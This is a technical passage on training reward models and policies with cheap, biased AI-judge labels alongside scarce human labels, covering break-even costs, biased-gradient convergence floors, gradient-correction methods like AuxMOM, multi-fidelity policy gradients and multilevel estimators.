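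Fewer exact labels may be needed to break even if only a few features matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) shows that if a reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to $k\log(d/k)/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerator is about 46. At a bias of 0.05, that would lower the break-even point from 100,000 exact labels to about 4,600, up to a constant factor. The fit has to exploit the sparsity, for example by penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero.

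The developer can estimate $d$ roughly from judge labels, because random error depends on the number of directions whether or not the labels are biased. To do this, the developer trains reward models on, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 judge labels and tests each on further judge labels. If the error is still falling steeply at 4,000, 4,000 exact labels would also be too few. The experiment costs under \$1,000. It may underestimate $d$ if the judge's preferences are simpler than people's, since a reward model needs few labels to learn the preferences of a judge that scores only length and formatting.

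### Where the formula fails

The most doubtful assumption is that the total bias stays fixed as $d$ grows. If every new direction adds its own bias of 0.05, the total squared bias is $0.0025\,d$. The $d$ then cancels, and break-even returns to 100 exact labels for a model of any size. The actual behavior is probably between these two cases. A reward model too simple to detect bold text cannot learn a judge's preference for it, so a richer model learns more of the judge's bias, up to the full gap between the judge and the exact standard. A larger reward model is therefore a stronger reason to collect more labels than to accept biased ones.

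Correlated features cause a different problem, because their separate effects are hard to estimate. Suppose longer answers are usually more detailed, with a correlation of 0.9, so the data contain few long answers with little detail. Along the direction that separates length from detail, the variance of the features is 0.1 instead of 1, so the estimated weight has ten times the variance. This hardly matters on new pairs from the same source, where long answers with little detail are also rare, but it does matter when training leads the policy to write them.

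Judge labels are cheap enough that we can collect enough of them to offset the tenfold increase in variance. But a judge that mistakes length for detail errs in the direction where the variance increases, and the fit multiplies its squared bias by ten as well. Correlation therefore strengthens the case for judge labels only when the judge's errors lie in other directions.

Pukdee and colleagues generalize the 0.1 in this example to a quantity they call connectivity. It measures how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter on the test data, and the error bound is proportional to one over it. To see whether it matters in practice, they trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested every model on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

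| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF contains human choices between assistant replies, many of them about safety, while the preferences in UltraFeedback came from AI models. With equal numbers of pairs, approximate labels on suitable prompts beat human labels on unsuitable ones by eight points. The test favoured the approximate labels because another AI model had relabelled the test pairs, but a developer who plans to save money by reusing an old human dataset should still count its labels as worth less than new ones. High connectivity doesn't guarantee good results either. SHP had the highest connectivity, but the reward differences learned from it were smaller, which makes pairs harder to rank.

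Squared error also overstates the harm from biases that leave rankings intact. For example, the judge that flips 40% of its labels at random is off by 32 points on a 90% preference. If all of that error counted as bias, three exact labels would be better than any number of the judge's. But multiplying the judge's rewards by a constant restores most of the lost strength, so the $b$ in the formula should be the bias that remains after the best rescaling. Pukdee and colleagues point out that two responses stay in the right order as long as the error in their reward difference is smaller than the difference itself. A 60% preference corresponds to a difference of 0.41 in Bradley–Terry reward and a 90% preference to 2.2, so a modest bias reverses only weak preferences.

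Even exact labels can't bring the error below a certain floor when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 points when the preferences followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. Judge labels fitted with the same model share this floor, so it largely cancels out when the two kinds of labels are compared.

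### When judge labels reduce the need for exact ones

The break-even comparison treats the two kinds of label as alternatives. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) ask when a large biased dataset reduces the number of exact labels a developer needs. Without exact labels, training can at best reach the judge policy, which is the policy that is optimal for the judge.

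Zhu and colleagues prove that judge labels reduce the number of exact labels needed if the judge policy and the exact policy together satisfy four conditions. The exact policy is the one that is optimal under the exact standard. They illustrate the conditions with a student doctor, whose advice is plentiful, and an experienced doctor, whose advice is scarce.

The two policies must have *shared level sets*, meaning that the judge policy gives two prompts the same distribution of responses if and only if the exact policy does. A student doctor who prescribes badly can still meet this condition by recognizing when two patients describe the same complaint in different words. A judge that ignores whether a patient is pregnant breaks it, because the judge policy would then give the same advice to two patients whom an expert would advise differently. A correction that starts from the judge policy's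 answer cannot tell those patients apart.

*Image inclusion* requires every distribution of responses that the exact policy uses to appear somewhere in the judge policy, even if for the wrong prompts. A student who knows all the standard treatments but often picks the wrong one meets this condition. But if a judge always marks down the advice to see a specialist, so that the judge policy never gives it, reassigning that policy's answers to different prompts cannot bring the advice back.

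*Low-dimensional encoding.* A list of $D$ numbers must be enough to specify any of the judge policy's response distributions, and similar distributions must have similar lists. Advice on common illnesses could plausibly meet this condition, because the diagnosis, treatment and urgency settle most of the answer. A general assistant that writes poems, code and legal letters might technically meet it too, but $D$ would be too large to be useful.

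*Lipschitz continuity* requires that when the judge policy gives similar answers to two prompts, the exact policy's answers are also similar. The condition holds if the student's doses always stay close to the expert's, but fails if the student gives nearly the same advice for a harmless rash and one that is an emergency. Zhu and colleagues would not expect crowd workers or adversarial raters to satisfy it.

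Under these conditions, the exact policy is the judge policy with one small function inserted:

$$\tilde\pi = \phi\circ\Theta\circ\tau, \qquad \pi^\dagger = \phi\circ\Theta\circ a\circ\tau$$

$\tilde\pi$ is the judge policy and $\pi^\dagger$ is the exact policy. The encoder $\tau$ turns a prompt into a short code, and the linear map $\Theta$ and decoder $\phi$ turn the code into a distribution over responses. The adapter $a$ changes one code into another. Training has two stages, both using the DPO loss. The developer first learns $\tau$, $\Theta$ and $\phi$ from judge labels, then freezes them and learns only $a$ from exact labels.

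Learning from judge labels first reduces the number of directions that exact labels have to determine. The number of exact labels needed to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ then grows roughly as $(c\sqrt{D}/\varepsilon)^{D}$, where $c$ combines several constants. Without judge labels, the exponent is the dimension of a general-purpose representation of prompts, which is far larger than $D$. This comparison assumes that the first stage has recovered its three functions perfectly.

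The guarantee is far too loose for deciding how many exact labels to collect. With a $D$ of only 2, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and the smoothness constants set to 1, the full expression gives about 2.7 billion. The guarantee explains how judge labels can help, but a real project has to find the number it needs by experiment.

In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues combine shared level sets and Lipschitz continuity into one inequality, which requires the exact policy's answers to two prompts to differ by at most a constant times the difference between the judge policy's answers. This condition is weaker because it lets the judge policy draw needless distinctions, such as answering differently when a prompt uses British spelling, as long as it doesn't miss distinctions that matter. The slides give a toy example that meets the conditions. Prompts have five features, there are three possible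 responses, and the judge policy's log-probabilities are the exact ones divided by 5, up to normalization. The judge policy ranks the responses in the same order but gives them more even probabilities, much like a policy trained on randomly flipped labels.

A developer can't fully verify the conditions without already having the exact policy, but can look for violations. For example, experts could write pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact, such as a pregnancy or an allergy, and attach the same two responses to both. If the judge's verdict never changes when the experts' does, the judge probably doesn't account for that fact, and the policy will not learn to respond to it from the judge's labels.

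### Experiments with judge-only and human-only training

In the best-known comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, Lee and colleagues (2023) found the two roughly level, but their AI judges were several generations older than today's. Even the original RLAIF assistant had a reward model that learned only harmlessness from AI labels and learned helpfulness from human ones, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

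More recently, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained with DPO on the original human labels with policies trained on labels from GPT-4o, using dialogues from HH-RLHF and summaries of forum posts from TL;DR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each policy's responses with those of the model before preference training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
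|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's agreement with human labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Win rate after training on GPT-4o labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate after training on human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels worked almost as well as training on human labels, and the one-point gap may be noise. For dialogue, training on its labels brought no improvement, although GPT-4o agreed with people on three-quarters of the pairs. Agreement predicts these results poorly. The smaller GPT-4o mini agreed with the human labels on about 73% of summary pairs, less often than GPT-4o did on dialogue, yet the policy trained on its labels reached a win rate of 56.4%.

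Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the judge's labels without human help. They trained a reward model on the labels, used it to filter out suspicious ones, and repeated the cycle five times. Accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% on dialogue and from 74.7% to 75.2% on summaries, as the bias term predicts.

This experiment equalizes the number of labels, not the cost. At \$5 per human label and \$0.05 per judge label, the human-only policy's labels would have cost a hundred times as much. On summaries, that extra spending buys only one point, so judge labels alone are clearly the better value. The dialogue result is harder to interpret. More GPT-4o labels might have helped a little, but an equal-cost test would also have cut the human dataset to a hundredth of its size, and it is unknown whether its advantage would have remained.

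A recent experiment by Xia and colleagues leaves the same gap. It compares a policy trained entirely on exact labels with one trained on a mixture that is 80% simulated judge labels. On movie reviews, the first beat the starting model 96% of the time and the second 84%. The datasets are the same size, so the costs again differ. The simulated judge is also the exact labeller with 40% of its labels flipped at random, so the experiment tests a weak signal rather than a misleading one.

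*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of choosing response pairs, using a large language model in place of human annotators throughout. That makes large controlled experiments affordable, but they contain no exact labels to compare with. Work on sending some comparisons to people and the rest to a model is more relevant to the budget question. But according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the main experiments on this approach tested reward models and the selection of the best of several responses, and did not show whether the gains carry over to DPO or reinforcement learning.

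None of these comparisons spends the same amount on judge-only and exact-only training, so the best evidence for a particular project is a small pilot that does. With \$1,000 for each, the developer could train one policy on 200 exact labels and another on 20,000 judge labels, then have people compare their responses. The result would apply only to that budget. As spending grows, the policy trained on exact labels keeps improving while bias limits the one trained on judge labels, so judge labels could win narrowly at \$1,000 but lose at \$20,000.

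Developers can also partly control the price of an exact label. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses. At \$5 per choice, annotators earn about \$43 an hour, and 4,000 choices take about 466 hours. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average time rose to only 455 seconds, and the extra marks yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one.

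At the same hourly rate, \$20,000 would then buy about 38,000 pairs, well above the 5,000 at which exact labels overtake the judge in the 50-direction example. Those pairs carry less information than 38,000 independent labels would, because most are synthetic and about ten come from each pair of responses. But exact labels would still beat the judge if the pairs carried even a fifth as much information.

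## Training with approximate gradients and correcting them

The break-even formula compares two finished fits, one to exact labels and one to judge labels. A developer who has both kinds of label must also choose how to use them in the thousands of small gradient steps that make up a training run. Pooling them leaves most of the judge's bias in place, but a few exact labels can remove far more of it if the algorithm uses them to correct the judge's gradient.

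### What bias does over many steps

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, split the gradient used at each step into three parts:

$$\hat g_t = \nabla f(\theta_t) + e(\theta_t) + n_t$$

In preference training, $\nabla f$ is the gradient that unlimited exact labels would give. The bias $e$ is the error that remains after averaging over every possible batch, and the noise $n_t$ averages to zero. Ajalloeian and Stich assume that the bias has a limited size:

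$$\|e(\theta)\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 + \zeta^2, \qquad 0 \le m < 1$$

The first term shrinks as training approaches the optimum and the exact gradient fades. The second, $\zeta^2$, stays. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, provided $\eta$ is small enough, the average squared gradient satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-m}\left(\frac{2F}{\eta T} + \eta L\sigma^2 + \zeta^2\right)$$

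where $F$ is how far the starting loss lies above the minimum, $L$ is the largest curvature of the loss, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. More steps shrink the first term in the brackets and smaller steps shrink the second. Neither affects $\zeta^2$, the floor set by the squared bias.

Suppose $F$, $L$ and $\sigma^2$ all equal 1, $m$ is 0 and the bias has size 0.05, so $\zeta^2$ is 0.0025. With the best step size, a million steps reduce the sum of the first two terms to 0.0028. A hundred million steps reduce it to 0.0003, but the floor is still 0.0025. Ajalloeian and Stich also construct a gradient error that makes training stop exactly at $\zeta^2/(1-m)$, so no better guarantee is possible under these assumptions.

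They checked the error floor on a least-squares problem with ten parameters by adding a constant to every gradient. Adding 0.001 changed the final error only when the gradients had no noise, while adding 0.1 dominated the noise. A bias that would limit a long run may therefore go unnoticed in a short, noisy one.

Bias of the kind that $m$ measures only slows training. Some systems reduce communication between machines by sending only the largest 1% of a gradient's coordinates, which severely distorts the gradient. Ajalloeian and Stich trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It reached the same training error as a network trained on full gradients, but took longer.

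The judge that flips 40% of its labels at random produces both kinds of bias. At the start of training, its gradient points in the right direction but is a fifth of the correct length, so the bias is proportional to the exact gradient. Later, its gradient vanishes too early. For a pair where 90% of people prefer one response, it reaches zero once the model predicts 58%, while the exact gradient would keep raising the prediction.

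The damage also depends on the shape of the loss. If the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, the excess loss at the floor is at most $\zeta^2/(2\mu(1-m))$, so the same bias can cause ten times as much excess loss where the curvature is a tenth as large. Without curvature, there may be no floor. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that becomes a straight line with slope 1 to the right of its minimum. A constant bias of −2 turns that slope into −1, so every step there moves further from the minimum. Penalties on distance from the starting point, such as the KL penalty, add curvature and so limit this kind of drift.

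### Alternating exact and judge steps

*Optimization with Access to Auxiliary Information* (Chayti and Karimireddy, 2022) studies training with two losses. The goal is to minimize the target loss $f$, but its gradients are hard to obtain or scarce, so training also uses a helper loss $h$ whose gradients are easy to obtain. In preference training, $f$ is the loss on exact labels and $h$ is the loss on judge labels.

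A simple approach uses an exact gradient whenever one is available and helper gradients the rest of the time. Chayti and Karimireddy prove that this approach cannot in general reduce the average squared gradient below a constant times $\zeta^2$, even if both gradients are noise-free and both losses have the same curvature.

Their proof uses a problem small enough to work by hand. The target is $f(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$ and whose minimum is at 0. The helper is $h(x) = (x-1)^2/2$, whose gradient is $x-1$ and whose minimum is at 1. With a step size of 0.1, an exact step turns $x$ into $0.9x$ and a helper step turns it into $0.9x + 0.1$. One exact step followed by nine helper steps gives

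$$x \;\to\; 0.9^{10}x + (1 - 0.9^9) \approx 0.349\,x + 0.613$$

which settles at $0.613/0.651 \approx 0.94$. In every cycle, the exact step pulls $x$ down to 0.85 and the nine helper steps push it back up. Smaller steps hardly help, because the resting point then approaches 0.9, the helper's share of the steps. In a run with one exact step for every 300 judge steps, the ratio in the mixed \$20,000 purchase, it would be about 0.997.

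Chayti and Karimireddy's correction keeps the nine cheap steps but changes their direction. At the start of each cycle, the algorithm saves a snapshot $x$ of the parameters and computes both gradients there. It then moves a second copy of the parameters, $y$, which starts at $x$:

$$y \;\leftarrow\; y - \eta\,\big[\nabla h(y) - \nabla h(x) + \nabla f(x)\big]$$

The bracket is the helper gradient at the current point, minus the helper gradient at the snapshot, plus the exact gradient at the snapshot. In the toy problem it equals $(y-1) - (x-1) + x = y$, the exact gradient at $y$. Every step now multiplies the error by 0.9, and $x$ goes to 0. In the table, each method starts at 1 and may use one exact gradient per cycle.

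| Cycles | Exact steps only | Helper steps, uncorrected | Helper steps, corrected | Corrected, helper twice as curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

The last column uses a helper with gradient $2x - 1$. The bracket is then $y + (y - x)$, which differs from the correct value $y$ by the distance from the snapshot. The method still converges to 0 because that distance shrinks along with the error, but it takes more cycles. If the helper's curvature were 11 times the target's, each cycle would remove 9% of the error, slightly less than the 10% that a single exact step removes.

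### SVRG and AuxMOM

The correction comes from a method that Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang introduced in 2013, stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG). It trains on a fixed dataset of $n$ examples, where $f$ is the average of the individual losses $f_i$. SVRG first computes the full gradient $\nabla f(x)$ at a snapshot, which takes a pass over all $n$ examples. At each of the following steps it picks one example at random and moves along

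$$\nabla f_i(y) - \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla f(x)$$

After several such steps it takes a new snapshot. The difference between the last two terms averages to zero over the examples, so the direction is right on average. It is also much less noisy than $\nabla f_i(y)$ alone as long as $y$ is near $x$, because an example that gives an unusual gradient at $y$ probably gives a similar one at $x$. The snapshot gradient is a control variate, an easy-to-compute quantity that is correlated with the one being estimated and reduces the variance of the estimate without adding bias.

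Chayti and Karimireddy replace the single example $f_i$ with a different loss, $h$. SVRG's correction removes noise, while theirs removes bias.

In practice the exact gradient at the snapshot is itself an estimate from a few labels. AuxMOM, Chayti and Karimireddy's main algorithm, therefore keeps a running average of the correction. For preference training it would work like this:

1. Draw a batch from the audit sample. At the current parameters $x$, compute the gradient from the exact labels and the gradient from the judge labels, and subtract the second from the first.
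2. Blend the difference into the running average: $c \leftarrow (1-a)\,c + a\,(g_f - g_h)$, where $a$ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Starting from $y = x$, take $K$ steps on fresh batches of judge labels, adding the correction each time: $y \leftarrow y - \eta\,(g_h(y) + c)$.
4. Set $x$ to the final $y$ and repeat.

The running average is the "momentum" in the name. When $a$ is small, the average covers many batches, which reduces noise but makes the correction lag behind the parameters.

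To reach an average squared gradient of $\varepsilon$, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs a number of exact gradients proportional, in the leading term, to the expression on the left. AuxMOM replaces it with the one on the right:

$$\frac{F\,L\,\sigma_f^2}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{F\,\delta\,\sigma_{f-h}^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The largest difference between the curvatures of $f$ and $h$, $\delta$, replaces the target's curvature $L$. The noise in the difference between the two gradients, $\sigma_{f-h}^2$, replaces the noise in the exact gradient, $\sigma_f^2$. If $\delta$ is a tenth of $L$ and the noise is the same, AuxMOM needs about a tenth as many exact gradients. This saving requires at least about $L/\delta$ judge steps per exact gradient, and more if the judge gradients are noisy. The size of the judge's bias does not appear in the expression.

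The noise in the difference between the exact and judge gradients adds up if the developer collects the two kinds of labels on separate comparisons, but much of it can cancel if both are on the same comparisons. In a linear Bradley–Terry model, the two gradients for one comparison are identical when the labels agree and differ by the full feature vector when they disagree. At the start of training, the difference is about as noisy as an exact gradient if the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, and its noise is 2.5 times smaller than an exact gradient's if the judge agrees 90% of the time.

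Chayti and Karimireddy also analyse AuxMVR, which replaces $\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ under a stricter assumption about the similarity of the two losses. They report that a variant of AuxMOM that applies momentum only to the exact gradient works well in practice and seems less sensitive to the step size, but they could not prove that it benefits from a small $\delta$.

### When the correction is one fixed vector

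For a linear Bradley–Terry reward, $\delta$ is zero. Let $X$ be the difference between two responses' features, $w$ the weights, and $y$ the label, 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. The loss on one comparison and its first two derivatives are

$$\ell = \log\big(1+e^{w\cdot X}\big) - y\,w\cdot X, \qquad \nabla\ell = \big(\sigma(w\cdot X)-y\big)X, \qquad \nabla^2\ell = \sigma(w\cdot X)\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot X)\big)\,XX^\top$$

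The label appears in the gradient but drops out of the curvature. On the same comparisons, exact and judge labels therefore give losses with identical curvature, and the gap between their gradients is the same at every $w$:

$$\nabla f - \nabla h = \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,X\big]$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that people and the judge prefer the first response. This is the directional bias $b$ from the audit. The developer can estimate it once and add it to every judge gradient for the rest of the run.

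In the earlier example with accuracy and length, adding $b$ to the judge's gradient moves the weights from 0.85 each to 1.39 for accuracy and 0.41 for length, the same weights that people's labels gave.

Chayti and Karimireddy tested an extreme version on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms described by 112 features. They trained on one third of the data with correct labels and used another third, with random labels, as the helper. AuxMOM still converged faster and reached a lower test loss than training without the helper. The features of the helper examples still supplied the curvature, even though their random labels held no information about mushrooms.

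These results are stated in terms of the number of exact gradients, but a developer pays for exact labels. A stored label can supply any number of gradients, but reusing it does not improve the estimate of $b$. If the judge agrees with people 75% of the time, the estimate of each component of $b$ has a variance of about $0.25/n$ after $n$ audited comparisons, the same as estimating the weight itself from $n$ exact labels. Correcting every direction can therefore replace a modest bias with a larger random error.

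With 50 directions and a total bias of 0.05, judge labels alone gave a typical error of 5.0 points and exact labels alone gave 5.6. If the developer instead buys 1,000 exact and 300,000 judge labels and corrects all 50 directions, the typical error is about 11 points. If all the bias lies in five known directions, such as length and formatting, correcting only those gives 3.6 points, which is better than using either kind of label alone. The developer has to know the five in advance, because picking them from the same 1,000 exact labels would make the correction look more accurate than it is.

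### Deep networks

A deep network's reward isn't linear in its parameters. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the rewards of the two responses, the curvature of the loss on one comparison is

$$\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla\Delta\,\nabla\Delta^\top + \big(\sigma(\Delta)-y\big)\,\nabla^2\Delta$$

The second term contains the label multiplied by the curvature of the reward. Subtracting the judge's version from the exact one leaves $\mathbb{E}[(q-p)\nabla^2\Delta]$, so $\delta$ is large when the judge is biased on comparisons where the network's reward curves sharply. When $\delta$ is large, the correction changes as the parameters move, and the developer has to keep re-estimating it. The same is true of DPO, where $\Delta$ comes from the log-probabilities of a whole language model. Chayti and Karimireddy say that the similarity condition does not hold in general, since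 deep networks may not even have bounded curvature.

A developer can avoid the problem by freezing a language model and training only a linear layer on top of it, as Pukdee and colleagues did. The correction is then a fixed vector again, but the frozen features limit what the reward model can learn.

Despite the lack of a guarantee, AuxMOM did well on small networks. Chayti and Karimireddy trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The helper used the same digits rotated by 0, 45, 90 or 180 degrees. Rotation can make one digit look like another, as when an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Each cycle used one gradient from upright digits and nine helper steps. When training simply alternated between the two, accuracy on upright digits fell as the angle grew. With AuxMOM, the angle made little difference, and adding helper steps made training faster,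 up to a point. The results were similar when the helper instead used upright digits with some wrong labels.

In another test, the helper was a random fifth of the training images. Training on that fifth alone lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and nearly 10 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With AuxMOM, occasional gradients from the full dataset were enough to recover the lost accuracy.

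These tests limited the number of exact gradients but not the number of correct labels used to compute them. Correction worked despite a large bias in a nonlinear network, but the tests did not measure how it performs with 1,000 exact labels. A large network could memorize that many labels, which would make the exact gradient at the snapshot misleadingly small.

A simpler method is to train on the helper first and then fine-tune on exact data, which resembles the common practice of training on synthetic preferences and finishing with human ones. Chayti and Karimireddy found that fine-tuning also overcomes the bias. It was slower than AuxMOM in most of their tests but faster on the toy problem with a $\delta$ of 10. Fine-tuning also lets a developer reuse the first stage for several targets, whereas AuxMOM has to start over for each one.

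### Correcting a policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the policy generates new responses at every update, so a stored exact gradient goes out of date. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, estimate the correction afresh each time. Their setting is robotics, where a developer has few samples from the real robot or an accurate simulator and plenty from a crude one. Let $G$ be the policy gradient estimate from an exact sample and $\tilde G$ the estimate from a matching cheap sample. The method, multi-fidelity policy gradients, uses

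$$Z = G + c\,(\tilde G - \tilde\mu)$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the average of $\tilde G$, estimated from a much larger set of cheap samples. The bracket averages to zero, so $Z$ has the same average as $G$ for any fixed $c$. If cheap samples are unlimited, the best choice of $c$ gives

$$\text{Var}(Z) = (1-\rho^2)\,\text{Var}(G)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $G$ and $\tilde G$. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is worth about five times as many exact samples. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% and is worth only a third more.

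Low-fidelity samples can be badly biased and still help, since only their correlation with the exact samples matters. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave the low-fidelity simulator the negative of the true reward. A simulated robot trained only in that simulator learned to end each attempt as quickly as possible. Multi-fidelity training used the negative correlation and clearly beat training on exact samples alone.

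The algorithm makes $\rho$ large by starting both simulators in the same state and using the same random numbers to choose actions. This is easier with a language model because a person and a judge can score the same response. Liu and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions the method converges to a policy where the exact gradient is zero, and that the noise term in the error bound shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^2$.

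The main experiments used three simulated robots and set gravity or friction in the accurate simulator to between half and five times its value in the approximate simulator. That gave 15 settings, with 20 runs of each method per setting. Every update used 100 samples from the accurate simulator and up to 100 times as many from the approximate one.

For two of the robots, the low-fidelity data was harmless or useful. With changes of up to a factor of two, multi-fidelity training was the only method that significantly outperformed exact-only training in all eight settings. At a factor of five, the correlation almost vanished and multi-fidelity training did about as well as exact-only training. For the third robot, the low-fidelity data was harmful, and multi-fidelity training made little difference with changes of up to a factor of two.

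Liu and colleagues also counted collapses, meaning settings in which a method's median final score was less than half that of exact-only training. Across the 15 main settings and 24 smaller tests with five runs each, the totals were:

| Method | Collapses in 39 settings |
|---|---|
| Multi-fidelity policy gradients | 2 |
| PAR, which penalizes cheap samples that look unrealistic | 4 |
| DARC, which adjusts cheap rewards using learned classifiers | 12 |
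| Cheap samples only | 13 |

PAR sometimes scored higher than multi-fidelity training, but it needed separate tuning for each task. Multi-fidelity training misses some possible gains because it uses low-fidelity samples only to reduce noise. It helps most when exact data is scarce. In one setting, it produced large gains with 100 or 200 exact samples per update and little or none above 500.

The main obstacle to using human labels is price. An update with 100 exact and 10,000 judge scores costs \$1,000, so the \$20,000 budget pays for 20 updates, while the robots trained for about 10,000 updates. The method is better suited to exact checks that cost a fraction of a cent, such as running a full test suite instead of a few quick tests.

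### Judges whose accuracy has a price

So far we have assumed that the judge's bias is constant. A developer can often reduce it by paying for a larger judge or longer reasoning, so they must decide how much to spend on accuracy at each step.

Gradients need little accuracy early in training, because the bound by Ajalloeian and Stich allows any bias smaller than the gradient, and gradients tend to be largest at the start. *Stochastic Optimization Algorithms for Problems with Controllable Biased Oracles* (Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with biased gradients, which take little computation, and makes them more accurate as the measured gradient shrinks. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows at the same rate as with accurate gradients throughout, and the savings come mostly in the early steps. A developer could imitate this algorithm by having the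 judge answer immediately at first and reason at length near the end of training.

Multilevel Monte Carlo instead combines cheap and expensive estimates at the same stage of training. Asi, Carmon and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods*, use a particularly simple version. Let $A_0, A_1, A_2, \dots$ be estimates of the same quantity, each costing twice as much as the one before and coming closer to the truth. The algorithm picks a level $J$ at random, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, to 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and returns

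$$A_0 + 2^J\,(A_J - A_{J-1})$$

If $J$ exceeds a chosen maximum, it returns $A_0$ alone. Level $j$ comes up with probability $2^{-j}$, which cancels the factor $2^j$, so the average is

$$A_0 + (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1) + \dots + (A_{\max} - A_{\max-1}) = A_{\max}$$

The multilevel estimate has the same bias as the highest level but rarely computes that level. With ten levels above the first, computing $A_{10}$ takes 1,024 units of work, while the multilevel estimate takes 16 on average. Asi and colleagues apply the method to the result of gradient descent on a convex problem. Their estimate has the same bias as running $T$ steps but takes only about $\log T$ steps on average.

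Correcting the bias this way adds noise. The tenth level rarely comes up, but when it does, the algorithm multiplies a difference by 1,024. The variance of Asi and colleagues' estimator stays under control because neighbouring levels get closer quickly enough, but occasional estimates are still extreme, and clipping them would bring back some of the bias. The researchers describe it as a tool for proofs and did not test it in practice.

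Two levels of judges are enough to show when the idea saves money. Suppose a fast judge costs \$0.05 per pair, a reasoning judge costs \$0.50, and they disagree on 5% of pairs. The developer wants to know how often the reasoning judge would prefer the shorter answer. Spending \$20,000 on the reasoning judge alone gives a standard error of 0.25 points. For the same amount, the developer can run the fast judge on 200,000 pairs and the reasoning judge on a random 20,000 of them, then add the average difference (reasoning minus fast) to the fast judge's average. This reduces the standard error to 0.19 points. Matching that with the reasoning judge alone would cost about \$36,000.

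Adding exact labels as a third level removes the remaining bias, but it is a poor use of the budget here. The budget covers 133,333 pairs labelled by the fast judge, with a tenth of them also labelled by the reasoning judge and a hundredth also given an exact label. If people disagree with the reasoning judge on 20% of pairs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 if the whole budget goes to 4,000 exact labels. Multilevel sampling works when neighbouring levels nearly always agree, and individual human labels are too noisy for that.

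*On the Bias-Variance-Cost Tradeoff of Stochastic Optimization* (2021) shows that a family of multilevel gradient methods beats simply using gradients with a fixed bias, on both convex and nonconvex problems. Most theory covers plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers, which give each parameter its own step size. *Convergence of Multi-Level Markov Chain Monte Carlo Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2026) extends multilevel gradients to these optimizers.

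The strongest result is recent and applies when accuracy is very expensive. In September 2026, Paing and Jacot (2026), in *Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive*, considered gradients with error $\delta$ that cost $\delta^{-\gamma}$ to compute. (This $\delta$ is the size of the error, not a difference in curvature.) Halving the error multiplies the cost by $2^\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is above 2, so that halving the error costs more than four times as much, the cost of bringing a convex loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum grows as

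$$\varepsilon^{-(\gamma+1)} \;\text{ with gradients of fixed accuracy}, \qquad \varepsilon^{-\gamma} \;\text{ with multilevel gradients}$$

The second rate is the same as for computing a single gradient to the required accuracy, which explains the paper's title. With a $\gamma$ of 3, making the target error ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as much compute instead of 10,000. Paing and Jacot prove that no algorithm using the same gradients can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

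The algorithm randomly chooses whether to run each level, separately from the others, and higher levels are less likely to run. This saves money because gradient descent averages out noise over many steps, so individual gradients can be very noisy as long as their average is accurate. If halving the error multiplies the cost by less than four, the method can remove the bias entirely at a finite expected cost. Above four it cannot, and the algorithm leaves some bias by design.

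Paing and Jacot tested the method on a least-squares problem with 131,072 unknowns, using levels that kept 1, 8, 64 or 512 of them. At the tightest target, multilevel gradients needed 10.9 times less computation than gradients of fixed accuracy, and 46 times less with a better way of computing each level. At loose targets, gradients of fixed accuracy needed less computation. Many preference projects probably have loose targets, because an audit of 400 pairs can't detect differences in bias of less than a few points.

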